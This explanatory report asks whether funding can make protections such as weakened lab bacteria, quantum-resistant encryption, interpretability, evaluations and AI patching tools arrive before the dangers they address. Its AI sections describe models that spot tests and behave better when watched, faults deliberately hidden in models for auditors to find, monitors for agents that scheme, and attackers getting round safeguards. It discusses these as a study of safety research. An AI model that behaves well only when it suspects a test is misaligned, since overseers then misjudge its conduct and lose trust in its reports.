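In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University joined DNA from two viruses, making what is known as recombinant DNA. Berg had planned to put DNA from one of them, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that bacteria would copy recombinant DNA, which made such experiments practical for many other laboratories.

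In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. Almost all researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Among the experiments allowed, the riskier ones would require both secure rooms and bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

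No such bacteria existed yet, so Roy Curtiss and colleagues at the University of Alabama in Birmingham set out to make them from a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. They disabled its ability to make a substance it needed for its cell wall, so that it should burst unless the laboratory supplied that substance. Some of the bacteria survived anyway by covering themselves in slime, so the researchers removed that ability too. Bile salts like those in the human gut also killed the finished strain, which the team called χ1776 after the year of American independence.

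In June 1976 the NIH issued rules that required this kind of strain for some experiments. No more than about one cell in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. NIH approved χ1776 the same year, less than two years after Asilomar. The strain was difficult to grow, but researchers used it, including a team in San Francisco that used it to copy the rat gene for insulin in 1977.

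### Was it the money or the rule?

The rule probably mattered more than the funding. NIH grants supported much of the research, but a single university laboratory did most of the work on the strain, using established methods of bacterial genetics. Anyone could have funded a similar strain before 1974, but hardly anyone had a reason to want one. The rule created demand immediately, because biologists now needed the strain to do the restricted experiments.

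In this case, the dangerous experiments had to wait until the protection was ready, whereas some protections can't be developed until the danger exists. If everyone obeys such a rule, the protection comes first even if it takes much longer than expected, and people who want to do the experiments have a strong reason to help finish the protection.

Funding helped enforce the rule because NIH could withhold grants from universities that broke it, and in the mid-1970s most American researchers with the necessary skills depended on public grants. This threat would have worked less well a few years later. Genentech, founded in 1976, helped make human insulin in bacteria in 1978 using genes that chemists had built from scratch, which the NIH rules did not cover. The rules did not bind governments working in secret either. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, but the Soviet Union was then starting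 a hidden programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons.

The protection came before the experiments it was for, but its benefit is harder to judge because those experiments may not have been very dangerous. Further research suggested that the standard laboratory strain was already unlikely to cause an epidemic, and NIH relaxed its rules substantially from 1978 onwards. The scientists could not have known this in 1974, and a pause of several months was a small sacrifice to find out.

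### Locks on nuclear weapons

The permissive action link, the coded lock for nuclear weapons, arrived long after the bomb. The United States used atomic bombs in 1945 and began keeping nuclear weapons in Western Europe in the mid-1950s. In late 1960 members of Congress visited bases there and found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs, with little to stop someone from taking one. Engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, were already working on a coded lock. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

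The locks cost little compared with the weapons. The main obstacle was the armed forces' worry that a lock might stop them from firing in a war, so the president had to create demand by ordering their use. American missile submarines had no comparable control until the 1990s. Sandberg observes that safety features added late often have little effect, because by then people have built equipment and habits around the original design.

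### Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators in the 1930s and later used them in spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, and the chemical company DuPont spent several years looking for substitutes.

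DuPont stopped most of its research on substitutes for CFCs around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely. It started again in 1986, a year after British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of CFCs, and they later agreed to phase them out. By the early 1990s, factories were making the main substitute for CFCs in refrigerators. Richer countries also set up a fund to help poorer ones switch.

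DuPont stopped and restarted its research on CFC substitutes as the prospect of regulation changed. This is unusually good evidence about timing because the company and the research were the same throughout. If DuPont had continued the work in 1980, the substitutes might have been ready about six years sooner. Most of the scientific knowledge was available, but the substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them without regulation.

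The substitutes for CFCs limited the damage to the ozone layer but arrived too late to prevent it. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about the 2060s. One of the main substitutes turned out to be a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce its use too.

### Solar power

Solar power, another substitute, arrived even later. Sandbrink and colleagues use low-emission technology as their model for changing the relative timing of inventions, but people had burned coal for centuries before Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. The first important customers were satellite builders, who cared more about weight and reliability than price.

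After the oil crisis of 1973, the United States and Japan funded solar research for energy security. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed producers a high price for solar electricity for 20 years. Chinese manufacturers then built enormous factories to meet the demand. By about 2020, new solar plants were cheaper than new coal plants in much of the world.

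According to Sandberg, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever sold has doubled. Ten doublings therefore cut the price to about 11% of its starting level (0.8¹⁰). The early doublings are cheap because they require far fewer panels. Going from 1 megawatt to about 1,000 takes ten doublings, as does going from 1,000 to a million. A government that buys early can therefore have a large effect on when a substitute becomes affordable.

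Subsidies very probably brought cheap solar power forward, perhaps by a decade or more, although the pattern does not prove that purchases caused all of the fall in price. Research also reduced costs, and lower prices increased sales. Cheap solar power still did not arrive before the damage from coal.

### The cases against the four tests

| Protection | Did effort move? | Did it arrive sooner? | Did it overtake the danger? | Did the lead last until use? |
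|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-resistant key exchange | Yes | Standards and deployment probably did | It is ahead, but might have been anyway | Too late for some recorded messages; otherwise not yet known |
| Quantum-resistant signatures | Yes | Standards probably did | Standards are ahead; deployment is unfinished | Not yet known |
| Weakened *E. coli* | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the experiments had to wait | Yes, where people followed the rule |
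| Nuclear weapon locks | Yes, by 1960 | Probably, because of the 1962 order | No, 17 years late | Does not apply |
| CFC substitutes | Yes, with a gap of about six years | Yes, because of regulation | No, but they limited the damage | Does not apply |
| Solar power | Yes | Yes, probably by many years | No | Does not apply |

Only the weakened bacterium clearly arrived before the danger, and that was mainly because of a rule. Quantum-resistant encryption better shows what research can achieve without delaying the danger, since governments and companies were spending heavily on quantum computers throughout. But quantum computers have been so slow to arrive that NIST's standards might have come first even if the contest had started several years later.

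### What the two early protections had in common

Both groups of researchers had an early and specific warning. Shor described the attack completely, and Berg's colleagues could name the experiments that worried them. But an early warning was not enough for the ozone layer. Chemists learned of the threat 11 years before anyone reported the hole, and DuPont still stopped its research when there seemed to be no market for the results.

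The researchers also knew what they were trying to make. NIH could limit how many bacteria survived, and Curtiss could count the survivors. Cryptographers had a harder task, because a scheme that resists every known attack may fail against the next one, as SIKE did. They could at least describe the attacker's tools and let rivals try to break each design.

Researchers could develop both protections before the danger existed. Cryptographers could design and attack the new schemes with pen, paper and ordinary computers. Curtiss could weaken *E. coli* with older genetic techniques and, without adding any dangerous DNA, test whether it survived.

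The most important thing these cases shared was time, which is also the hardest thing for a funder to supply. In genetic engineering, scientists stopped the dangerous work for a few months and then restricted it until the strain was ready. In cryptography, people have had more than 30 years so far because quantum computers are hard to build. NIST's contest took eight of those years, and the US government has set 2035 as its target for finishing the switch, 19 years after the call for proposals. If the danger had been due five years after that call, the same effort would not have finished the standards or deployed them widely in time.

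## Can funding bring interpretability and evaluation tools forward?

People who work on AI safety expect to have far less time to prepare for dangerously powerful AI than cryptographers have had for quantum computers. Two of the protections they want are interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how it tends to behave. With good enough tools, a developer could discover before release that a model deceives people.

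In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power. He bet that such a scan would exist within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those figures, the scan would arrive three to nine years after AI that powerful. Amodei hoped that export controls would give the United States a lead of one or two years, and that companies could use part of it to work on interpretability. Even two years would not close the gap, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average.

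Anthropic also aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That is much earlier than Amodei's forecast for the scan, though detecting "most" problems may be a much easier standard.

### The public and philanthropic programmes

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control, and robustness against deliberate attacks. DARPA launched it in June 2026 with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists 15 research challenges for university teams, which will get access to the computing power and models of leading AI companies. Each project lasts a year. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, 129 institutions had joined but no projects had started.

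Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The UK government hoped it would help safety keep pace with capabilities. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government then promised a second round, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely". The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. A single round may not keep people in the field, since many scientists who moved for an NIH grant returned to their old subjects afterwards.

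ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, is developing tools for formal verification through its Safeguarded AI programme. Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets a specification. Unlike a test, which checks particular cases, a proof covers every case the specification describes.

Charitable foundations have paid for similar work. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. The AI Safety Fund, which combines money from foundations and AI companies, gave 11 grantees more than $5 million in one round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grantee, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users.

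| Programme | Money | Aim | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's interpretability goal | Not published | Reliably detect most model problems by 2027 | A year left |
| AI Forge (US) | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first cycle | Interpretability, control and robustness for national security | Launched in June 2026 |
| Alignment Project (UK) | £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million | Alignment and control | About 60 projects funded; closed to applications |
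| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | Mathematical guarantees for AI-written software and control systems | Redirected towards cybersecurity |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40 million planned | Technical safety research | Closed |

### DARPA's first attempt

AI Forge is DARPA's second large programme of this kind. The first, on explainable AI, ran from 2017 to 2021 and paid 11 teams to build systems that could explain their decisions to a user, such as an analyst searching through photographs. A separate team of psychologists studied what makes an explanation useful.

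Some of the teams designed models that were easier to explain, while others explained existing models from the outside. Researchers at Boston University, for example, covered random parts of a photograph thousands of times, recorded how the model's confidence in its answer changed, and drew a heat map of the areas that mattered most. Their method works on almost any image classifier because it needs no access to the model's internals, but it doesn't show how the model used the highlighted areas.

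The teams also tested their explanations on thousands of people. Most preferred a system that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help.

Doctors and engineers still use heat maps to check image models, but the maps are much less useful for checking an AI agent that writes software for several hours. The timing was unlucky, because the programme began in May 2017, a month before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

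MIT research partly funded by DARPA has carried over better. David Bau and colleagues found that individual units in an image-generating network drew trees. When they switched those units off, the trees disappeared from the pictures. Researchers now do the same sort of experiment on language models. But Bau's group had started before the DARPA money arrived and had other funders, so nobody can say how much sooner the method came because of the programme.

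The plans for AI Forge also suggest that the earlier programme left most of the problem unsolved. Nine years after it began, DARPA still finds that many interpretability methods show only correlations and do not scale to larger models or more varied uses.

### The 2027 goal and the neuron results

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number. Early researchers hoped to understand a network one neuron at a time, but many neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to pictures of both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

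If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them. Anthropic did this by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the model being studied. The company found over 30 million concepts in one of its medium-sized models. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in its model.

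*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field had misread its evidence. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image model. With a changed architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in a language model have one main job, if positive and negative signals are counted separately.

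Two other studies support this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off all but the strongest neurons in the parts of a model handling each word. With 320 of 4,096 neurons left, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done through an Anthropic fellowship, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what triggers it. One neuron responded to text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, and added the name "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

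Larger models may still be harder to interpret. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about twenty times as many neurons, so tracing a single word through it still means examining far more of them.

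These results make the 2027 goal look more achievable than it did in April 2025, because researchers may be able to study a model's own parts without first training another network to untangle them. But even if researchers can read most neurons, they may not detect most problems. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The auditor could also compare the altered model with the original, but no clean original would exist if a model picked up a problem in its first stage of training.

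It is also unclear whether more money would have produced the neuron results sooner. If Cammarata is right, the field spent years improving tools to solve a problem that mostly didn't exist, and extra funding during those years might have gone to more work on sparse autoencoders. The recent work also relied on AI agents to run experiments and write descriptions of neurons, which would have been much harder in 2022.

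### Nobody has agreed what arrival means

Several interpretability results could be called the technology's arrival. By 2020, researchers could explain a car detector in an image model. By 2024, they could name millions of concepts in a commercial language model, and by 2025 they could trace how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. None of these results let a developer certify that a model was safe. Without an agreed standard, Anthropic could announce in 2027 that it had met its goal and critics could disagree, with no obvious way to settle the dispute.

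A funder could set a standard in advance for how reliably a method must find faults in models. Anthropic has run an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Such exercises would measure a method's reliability if they were repeated often enough. To be 95% confident that a method misses no more than 5% of planted faults, auditors would have to find 59 in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The exercises would also need to include models with no fault, to count false alarms. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because planted faults may be easier to find than ones that develop during training.

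### Tests that models recognise

An evaluation tool can also stop working after it has arrived, because a capable model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test. It will misbehave in 5% of tests if it recognises half of them, and in 1% if it recognises nine in ten. A developer who saw the rate fall from 10% to 1% might conclude that training had worked, even though the model still misbehaved in 10% of real tasks.

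More capable models should be better at spotting whatever makes a test look artificial, and they may have read published tests during training. A funder who pays for a realistic test this year may therefore need to pay for a new one next year. Most of the protections in the historical cases were less fragile. For example, testing the bacterium χ1776 did not make it better at surviving outside the laboratory. Encryption is the closest parallel because attackers keep improving, but cryptographers can at least assume that the schemes they test are not also the attackers.

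DARPA wants evaluators to use tests that change over time and to disrupt the environment in the middle of a task, so that an agent can't prepare. Interpretability may also help. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. This gave Anthropic a better idea of how the model might behave when it didn't suspect it was being tested.

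Interpretability tools can also become less reliable with use. Amodei compares them to a hidden exam and warns developers against training a model on the tools' results, because the tools would then no longer be an independent check. The same would happen more slowly if developers kept scanning a model and adjusting its training until the scan found no problems.

### Tools that need the model first

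Researchers can't examine a model before it exists, so some of the work can't be done before the danger arises. How much can be done earlier depends on whether methods transfer from one model to the next. Suppose fitting the tools to a new model takes four months, and a developer releases a new model every six months. The newest model is then unexamined for four months out of every six. If research on older models cut the fitting time to one month, it would be unexamined for one month out of every six.

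The developer could protect the public completely by finishing the scan before releasing the model, just as biologists waited for the weakened bacterium. Funding would shorten the wait, making the developer more likely to accept it. But the developer's staff may use the model before release, and a model that can act on its own could do harm inside the company.

The evidence is mixed on whether interpretability work on early models transfers to later ones. Bau's technique moved from image generators to language models, and Cammarata reports that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. But researchers drew wrong conclusions about later networks from the early image model. That model was hard to interpret partly because of its architecture, and engineers who wanted deeper networks to learn better accidentally made them easier to interpret. Methods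 may therefore transfer better than conclusions. In this case, work on capabilities also helped interpretability, so an earlier start on interpretability alone would have gained less.

Outside researchers can do a lot without the newest models. Amodei notes that many parts of interpretability need little computing power, and the best models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. But to study a dangerous ability that has appeared only in a company's unreleased model, researchers need the kind of access AI Forge promises.

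Amodei also argues that the race is not all or nothing, because each advance helps people diagnose more problems. A tool that catches a third of hidden faults would be far from an MRI, but it could still prevent some harm. It might also catch the first clear example of a model deceiving people for its own ends. Amodei thinks interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence, but he doubts that companies would slow down and says even compelling evidence would make a slowdown only barely possible. But a partial tool could be dangerous if a developer treats a clean scan as proof of safety, because the developer may then release a model it would otherwise have held back.

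### Would companies do the work anyway?

AI companies have their own reasons to want these tools. Banks in some countries must be able to explain why they refuse a mortgage, and Amodei expects interpretability to give Anthropic a commercial advantage in such industries. In April 2025, Goodfire raised $50 million, more than the Alignment Project's total funding, from investors including Anthropic. OpenAI once pledged a fifth of its computing power to alignment research. Some of the money in public programmes also comes from the companies, which might have spent it on safety anyway.

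ARIA had planned to fund a team to develop AI systems that could use its mathematical tools. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that the agency now expected many of those abilities "to come online soon by default". ARIA cancelled the call for applications shortly before it closed and put its effort into the tools themselves.

ARIA also cancelled a call for applications in areas such as energy and supply chains. It had hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a much safer system than a general chatbot. The plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that progress had proved this wrong. High-risk AI had reached the public before the safer system was ready. This is one programme's judgement, but ARIA had little reason to exaggerate its own setback.

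Public funders try to avoid duplication by choosing work that companies neglect. AI Forge concentrates on problems with no immediate commercial payoff, such as keeping an agent from leaking information between levels of secrecy. AISI chose topics because it thought safety researchers underrated them, according to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*. UK AISI's *Grants* describes another scheme, the Challenge Fund, for research that would not otherwise happen.

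These rules are sensible, but they show only what the funders intended. Applicants have an incentive to claim that nobody else would fund their work. Better evidence would come from following rejected applicants to see how many found money elsewhere and did the work anyway. Neglected topics may also have few specialists, and moving scientists far from their current work is expensive.

The case for funding is stronger when companies would do the work but keep the results to themselves. AI Forge expects its teams to publish under open-source licences, so all companies could use a tool that one might otherwise have developed privately. Outside researchers can also test whether a company's tools work, which the company has less incentive to do thoroughly.

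### AI systems as safety researchers

AI may soon do much of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

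The agents could measure each fault, so they knew when an idea had worked. Many questions in safety research can't be scored this way, so someone has to judge which projects are worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave AI models 92 pairs of safety proposals that experts had already judged, and asked them to choose the better proposal in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 70%. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

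This matters for the order of arrival because AI speeds up capabilities research as well. Suppose a safety project and a capabilities project start together and would each take 12 months without AI. The safety project involves 6 months of measurable work and 6 of judgement, while the capabilities project involves 10 and 2. If AI does the measurable work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the safety project takes 6.6 months and the capabilities project takes 3. Both speed up, but the safety project now finishes 3.6 months after the capabilities project.

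A funder could narrow that difference by replacing judgement with measurement. If better tests let AI do half of the remaining judgement work in the safety project, the project would take 3.9 months. Collections of models with hidden faults, or realistic tests that models cannot easily recognise as tests, would let AI researchers check their own progress. Such tests might be a better use of money than another year of the research that AI can already do, provided that funders keep replacing the tests that models learn to recognise.

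## Can funding put security tools ahead of AI attacks?

Progress is easier to judge in computer security than in interpretability, because people can usually agree on whether a security tool works. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something it shouldn't. A tool can prove it has found one by producing an input that crashes the program. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. It works if the same input no longer causes a crash and the program still does its job.

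### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran a contest for AI systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software. Forty-two teams entered. DARPA (2024) announced $2 million for each of the seven finalists, and the top three later won another $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, puts the total prize money at $30.5 million.

For the August 2025 final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models, and its system ran for about 143 hours without human help. Teams earned up to two points for proving that a flaw existed and up to six for patching it. Late answers earned as little as half the points, and teams with many wrong answers lost some of their score.

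Together, the teams found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%, but the organisers changed the rules and the programs between the two rounds, and AI models improved.

DARPA gave the average cost as $152 per task. A task could be a patch, a proof that a flaw existed, or a judgement on a bug report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the teams' total spending on computing and AI models at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. That figure includes a lot of duplicated work, since seven teams searched the same programs, but it leaves out salaries and prizes.

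The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the teams patched 12. Woeste reports that reviewers reproduced 27 issues, though some did not count as security problems under the projects' own rules.

### What happened to the tools

All seven teams published their code. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that more than six months later, the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that no longer existed. In *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025), however, the runner-up, Trail of Bits, announced a version of its system that runs on a typical laptop.

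Chin and colleagues built a shared platform for the tools and moved Atlantis onto it, where it found ten previously unknown flaws in eight projects. According to Woeste's later totals, the winning team has used the platform to find 25 flaws, nine of which have been fixed. Another finalist's system, FuzzingBrain, has found 62, and the projects' maintainers have patched 36 of them.

These results are useful but small for a $30.5 million contest. DARPA and its partner agency offered another $1.4 million, less than 5% of the prize money, to teams that put their technology into software for critical infrastructure.

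### Would general AI models have done it anyway?

Tests of ordinary coding agents on the contest's flaws provide unusually direct evidence about what would have happened without the contest. Zhang and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Code, running a model from February 2025, the 63 planted flaws and the inputs that triggered them. It correctly patched 33. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by members of the winning team, repeated the test with agents available in February 2026, using default settings. The best agent patched about 45.

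So six months after the final, a general-purpose agent could patch slightly more of the flaws than seven specialised systems had managed together. Its task was easier, because the researchers gave it each crash, while the contest systems had to find the flaws and work on many programs at once. But specialised design does not seem to have been a lasting advantage. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems on 19 of the contest's Java flaws. Claude Code fixed 16 and the best purpose-built design fixed 13, though Claude Code cost more to run.

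General agents also caught up on patch quality. A patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong, for example by stopping the crash but changing what the program does. In the first test, 38% of Claude Code's passing patches were wrong, compared with 16–21% for the more accurate contest systems. By February 2026, the rate for the best general agent was down to about 20%. Checking a patch is not always clear-cut, and Team Atlanta's researchers could measure these rates only by reading all 630 patches themselves.

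DARPA had run a similar contest before, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which machines attacked and defended programs without human help (DARPA, 2016). Those machines worked on software written for the contest and had no language models. Nearly a decade later, the finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge could use models that read ordinary code. These models were the missing prerequisite, and they came mainly from AI companies rather than DARPA. About 94% of the finalists' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

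The contest therefore probably brought automated patching forward by months rather than years. It could have had a larger effect if it encouraged AI companies to work on patching. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the finalists credits and technical help. Google DeepMind and OpenAI later released their own patching systems, but nobody has shown that the contest was the reason.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

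Patching fixes one flaw at a time, but developers can rule out many flaws from the start by choosing a safer programming language. In older languages such as C, a mistake can let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70% of the serious flaws in some of their largest products to such errors. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors.

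Google's Android team began writing most of its new code in safer languages and left much of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. This is good evidence that the approach works, but the drop took five years. DARPA now funds research on translating C into Rust automatically. AI should make translation much less work, though someone still has to check that the new program behaves like the old one. Safer languages also don't prevent other kinds of flaw. Java prevents most memory errors, yet the contest's organisers planted 23 of their 63 flaws in Java programs.

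A machine-checked proof can give a stronger guarantee. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, a small program that isolates the other programs on a computer from one another, does what its specification requires. DARPA later paid for a drone helicopter that used it, and professional hackers given access to one part of the helicopter's computer could not break into the rest.

The seL4 proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Wireshark, one of the programs in DARPA's final, has 4.9 million lines. At the same rate, a proof for Wireshark would take more than 11,000 person-years. AI can do much of this work, and ARIA's redirected programme is funding tools to help it do so. But people still have to write the specification, and the proof doesn't cover dangers they leave out. Proofs suit small programs that many others depend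 on, such as encryption libraries.

### Protecting model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. If criminals stole the best model for finding flaws on the day its developer finished it, defenders would have no head start. Protecting the weights prevents theft from shortening defenders' head start, but doesn't lengthen it.

Companies can protect an AI model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave the building. If the weights take up a terabyte and the connection carries at most a megabyte a second, copying them takes nearly 12 days, which gives security staff a chance to notice. Companies can also restrict how many people have access and keep the weights encrypted while the model is running. A 2024 RAND report concluded that protecting weights from the most capable states would take significantly more investment over several years.

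AI companies have a commercial reason to protect their models, but a theft would also harm people who are not their customers. Companies may therefore spend too little on security, and a public funder could pay for the missing research. The benefit is limited because rivals can distil a model without stealing its weights, or develop a similar one and publish it.

### Giving defenders access first

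In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. By May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a previous model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits better methods of using the models.

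This policy changed who could use the capability first, but not when it was invented. The head start was short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version, Fable 5, followed less than three months later, with safeguards against hacking.

On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, it also launched Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of the safeguards lifted. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, also share one model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Defenders no longer get the model earlier than everyone else, but approved ones can do more with it. Their advantage lasts only until attackers get round the safeguards or another developer publishes an equally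 capable model without them.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that freely available models have already made this policy obsolete. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding details that outsiders need to check its results. Mozilla's fixes are harder to dismiss, because Mozilla had to change its own code. But even if early access works very well for finding flaws, a few months may not be enough to fix them.

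### Six months to find, fix and install

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Defenders have to find a flaw, patch it, and get the patch installed within that lag.

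Anthropic reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers usually get up to 90 days before the finder publishes the flaw. Installing patches takes longer than writing them. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that, once patches were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US government had listed as already used by attackers.

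Suppose finding and checking a flaw takes 60 days, and half of the remaining unpatched systems install the patch every 55 days. The last column of the table then shows how many systems are still exposed when an open-weight model catches up.

| Lag of open-weight models | Time to write the patch | Time left to install it | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days (about 6.5 months) | 14 days | 126 days | 20% |
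| 200 days | 90 days | 50 days | 53% |
| 120 days (about 4 months) | 14 days | 46 days | 56% |
| 120 days | 90 days | None | 100% |

The installation rate is optimistic. It implies that only 1% of systems would still be exposed after a year, but Verizon found that about 8% of the flaws remained open. If automatic updates led half of the remaining systems to install the patch each week, the 53% in the second row would fall to less than 1%.

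The two-week average for writing a patch is also misleading, because it can include only patched flaws. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November, and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. Even if maintainers had written all of those patches in the previous six months, clearing the rest at that pace would take about three and a half years. Anthropic says it probably misses some patches, and many of the flaws may be minor. But some maintainers, who are often volunteers, have asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies can patch their own code faster. In three weeks, customers used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

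Defenders may have months while a flaw is secret but only days once a patch is published, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that AI can turn a security fix into a working attack before users receive the update.

Attackers had not obviously taken advantage of all this by the middle of 2026. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck said on the Open Source Security (2026) podcast that the number of reported flaws had risen sharply in the first half of the year, but the number that attackers used was not growing. These figures are a reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts, though they mostly predate the open-weight models that Epoch AI tested in October. Other people are also finding some of the same flaws as Anthropic. VulnCheck found several that were patched before Anthropic reported them, so attackers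 with similar models could probably find some too.

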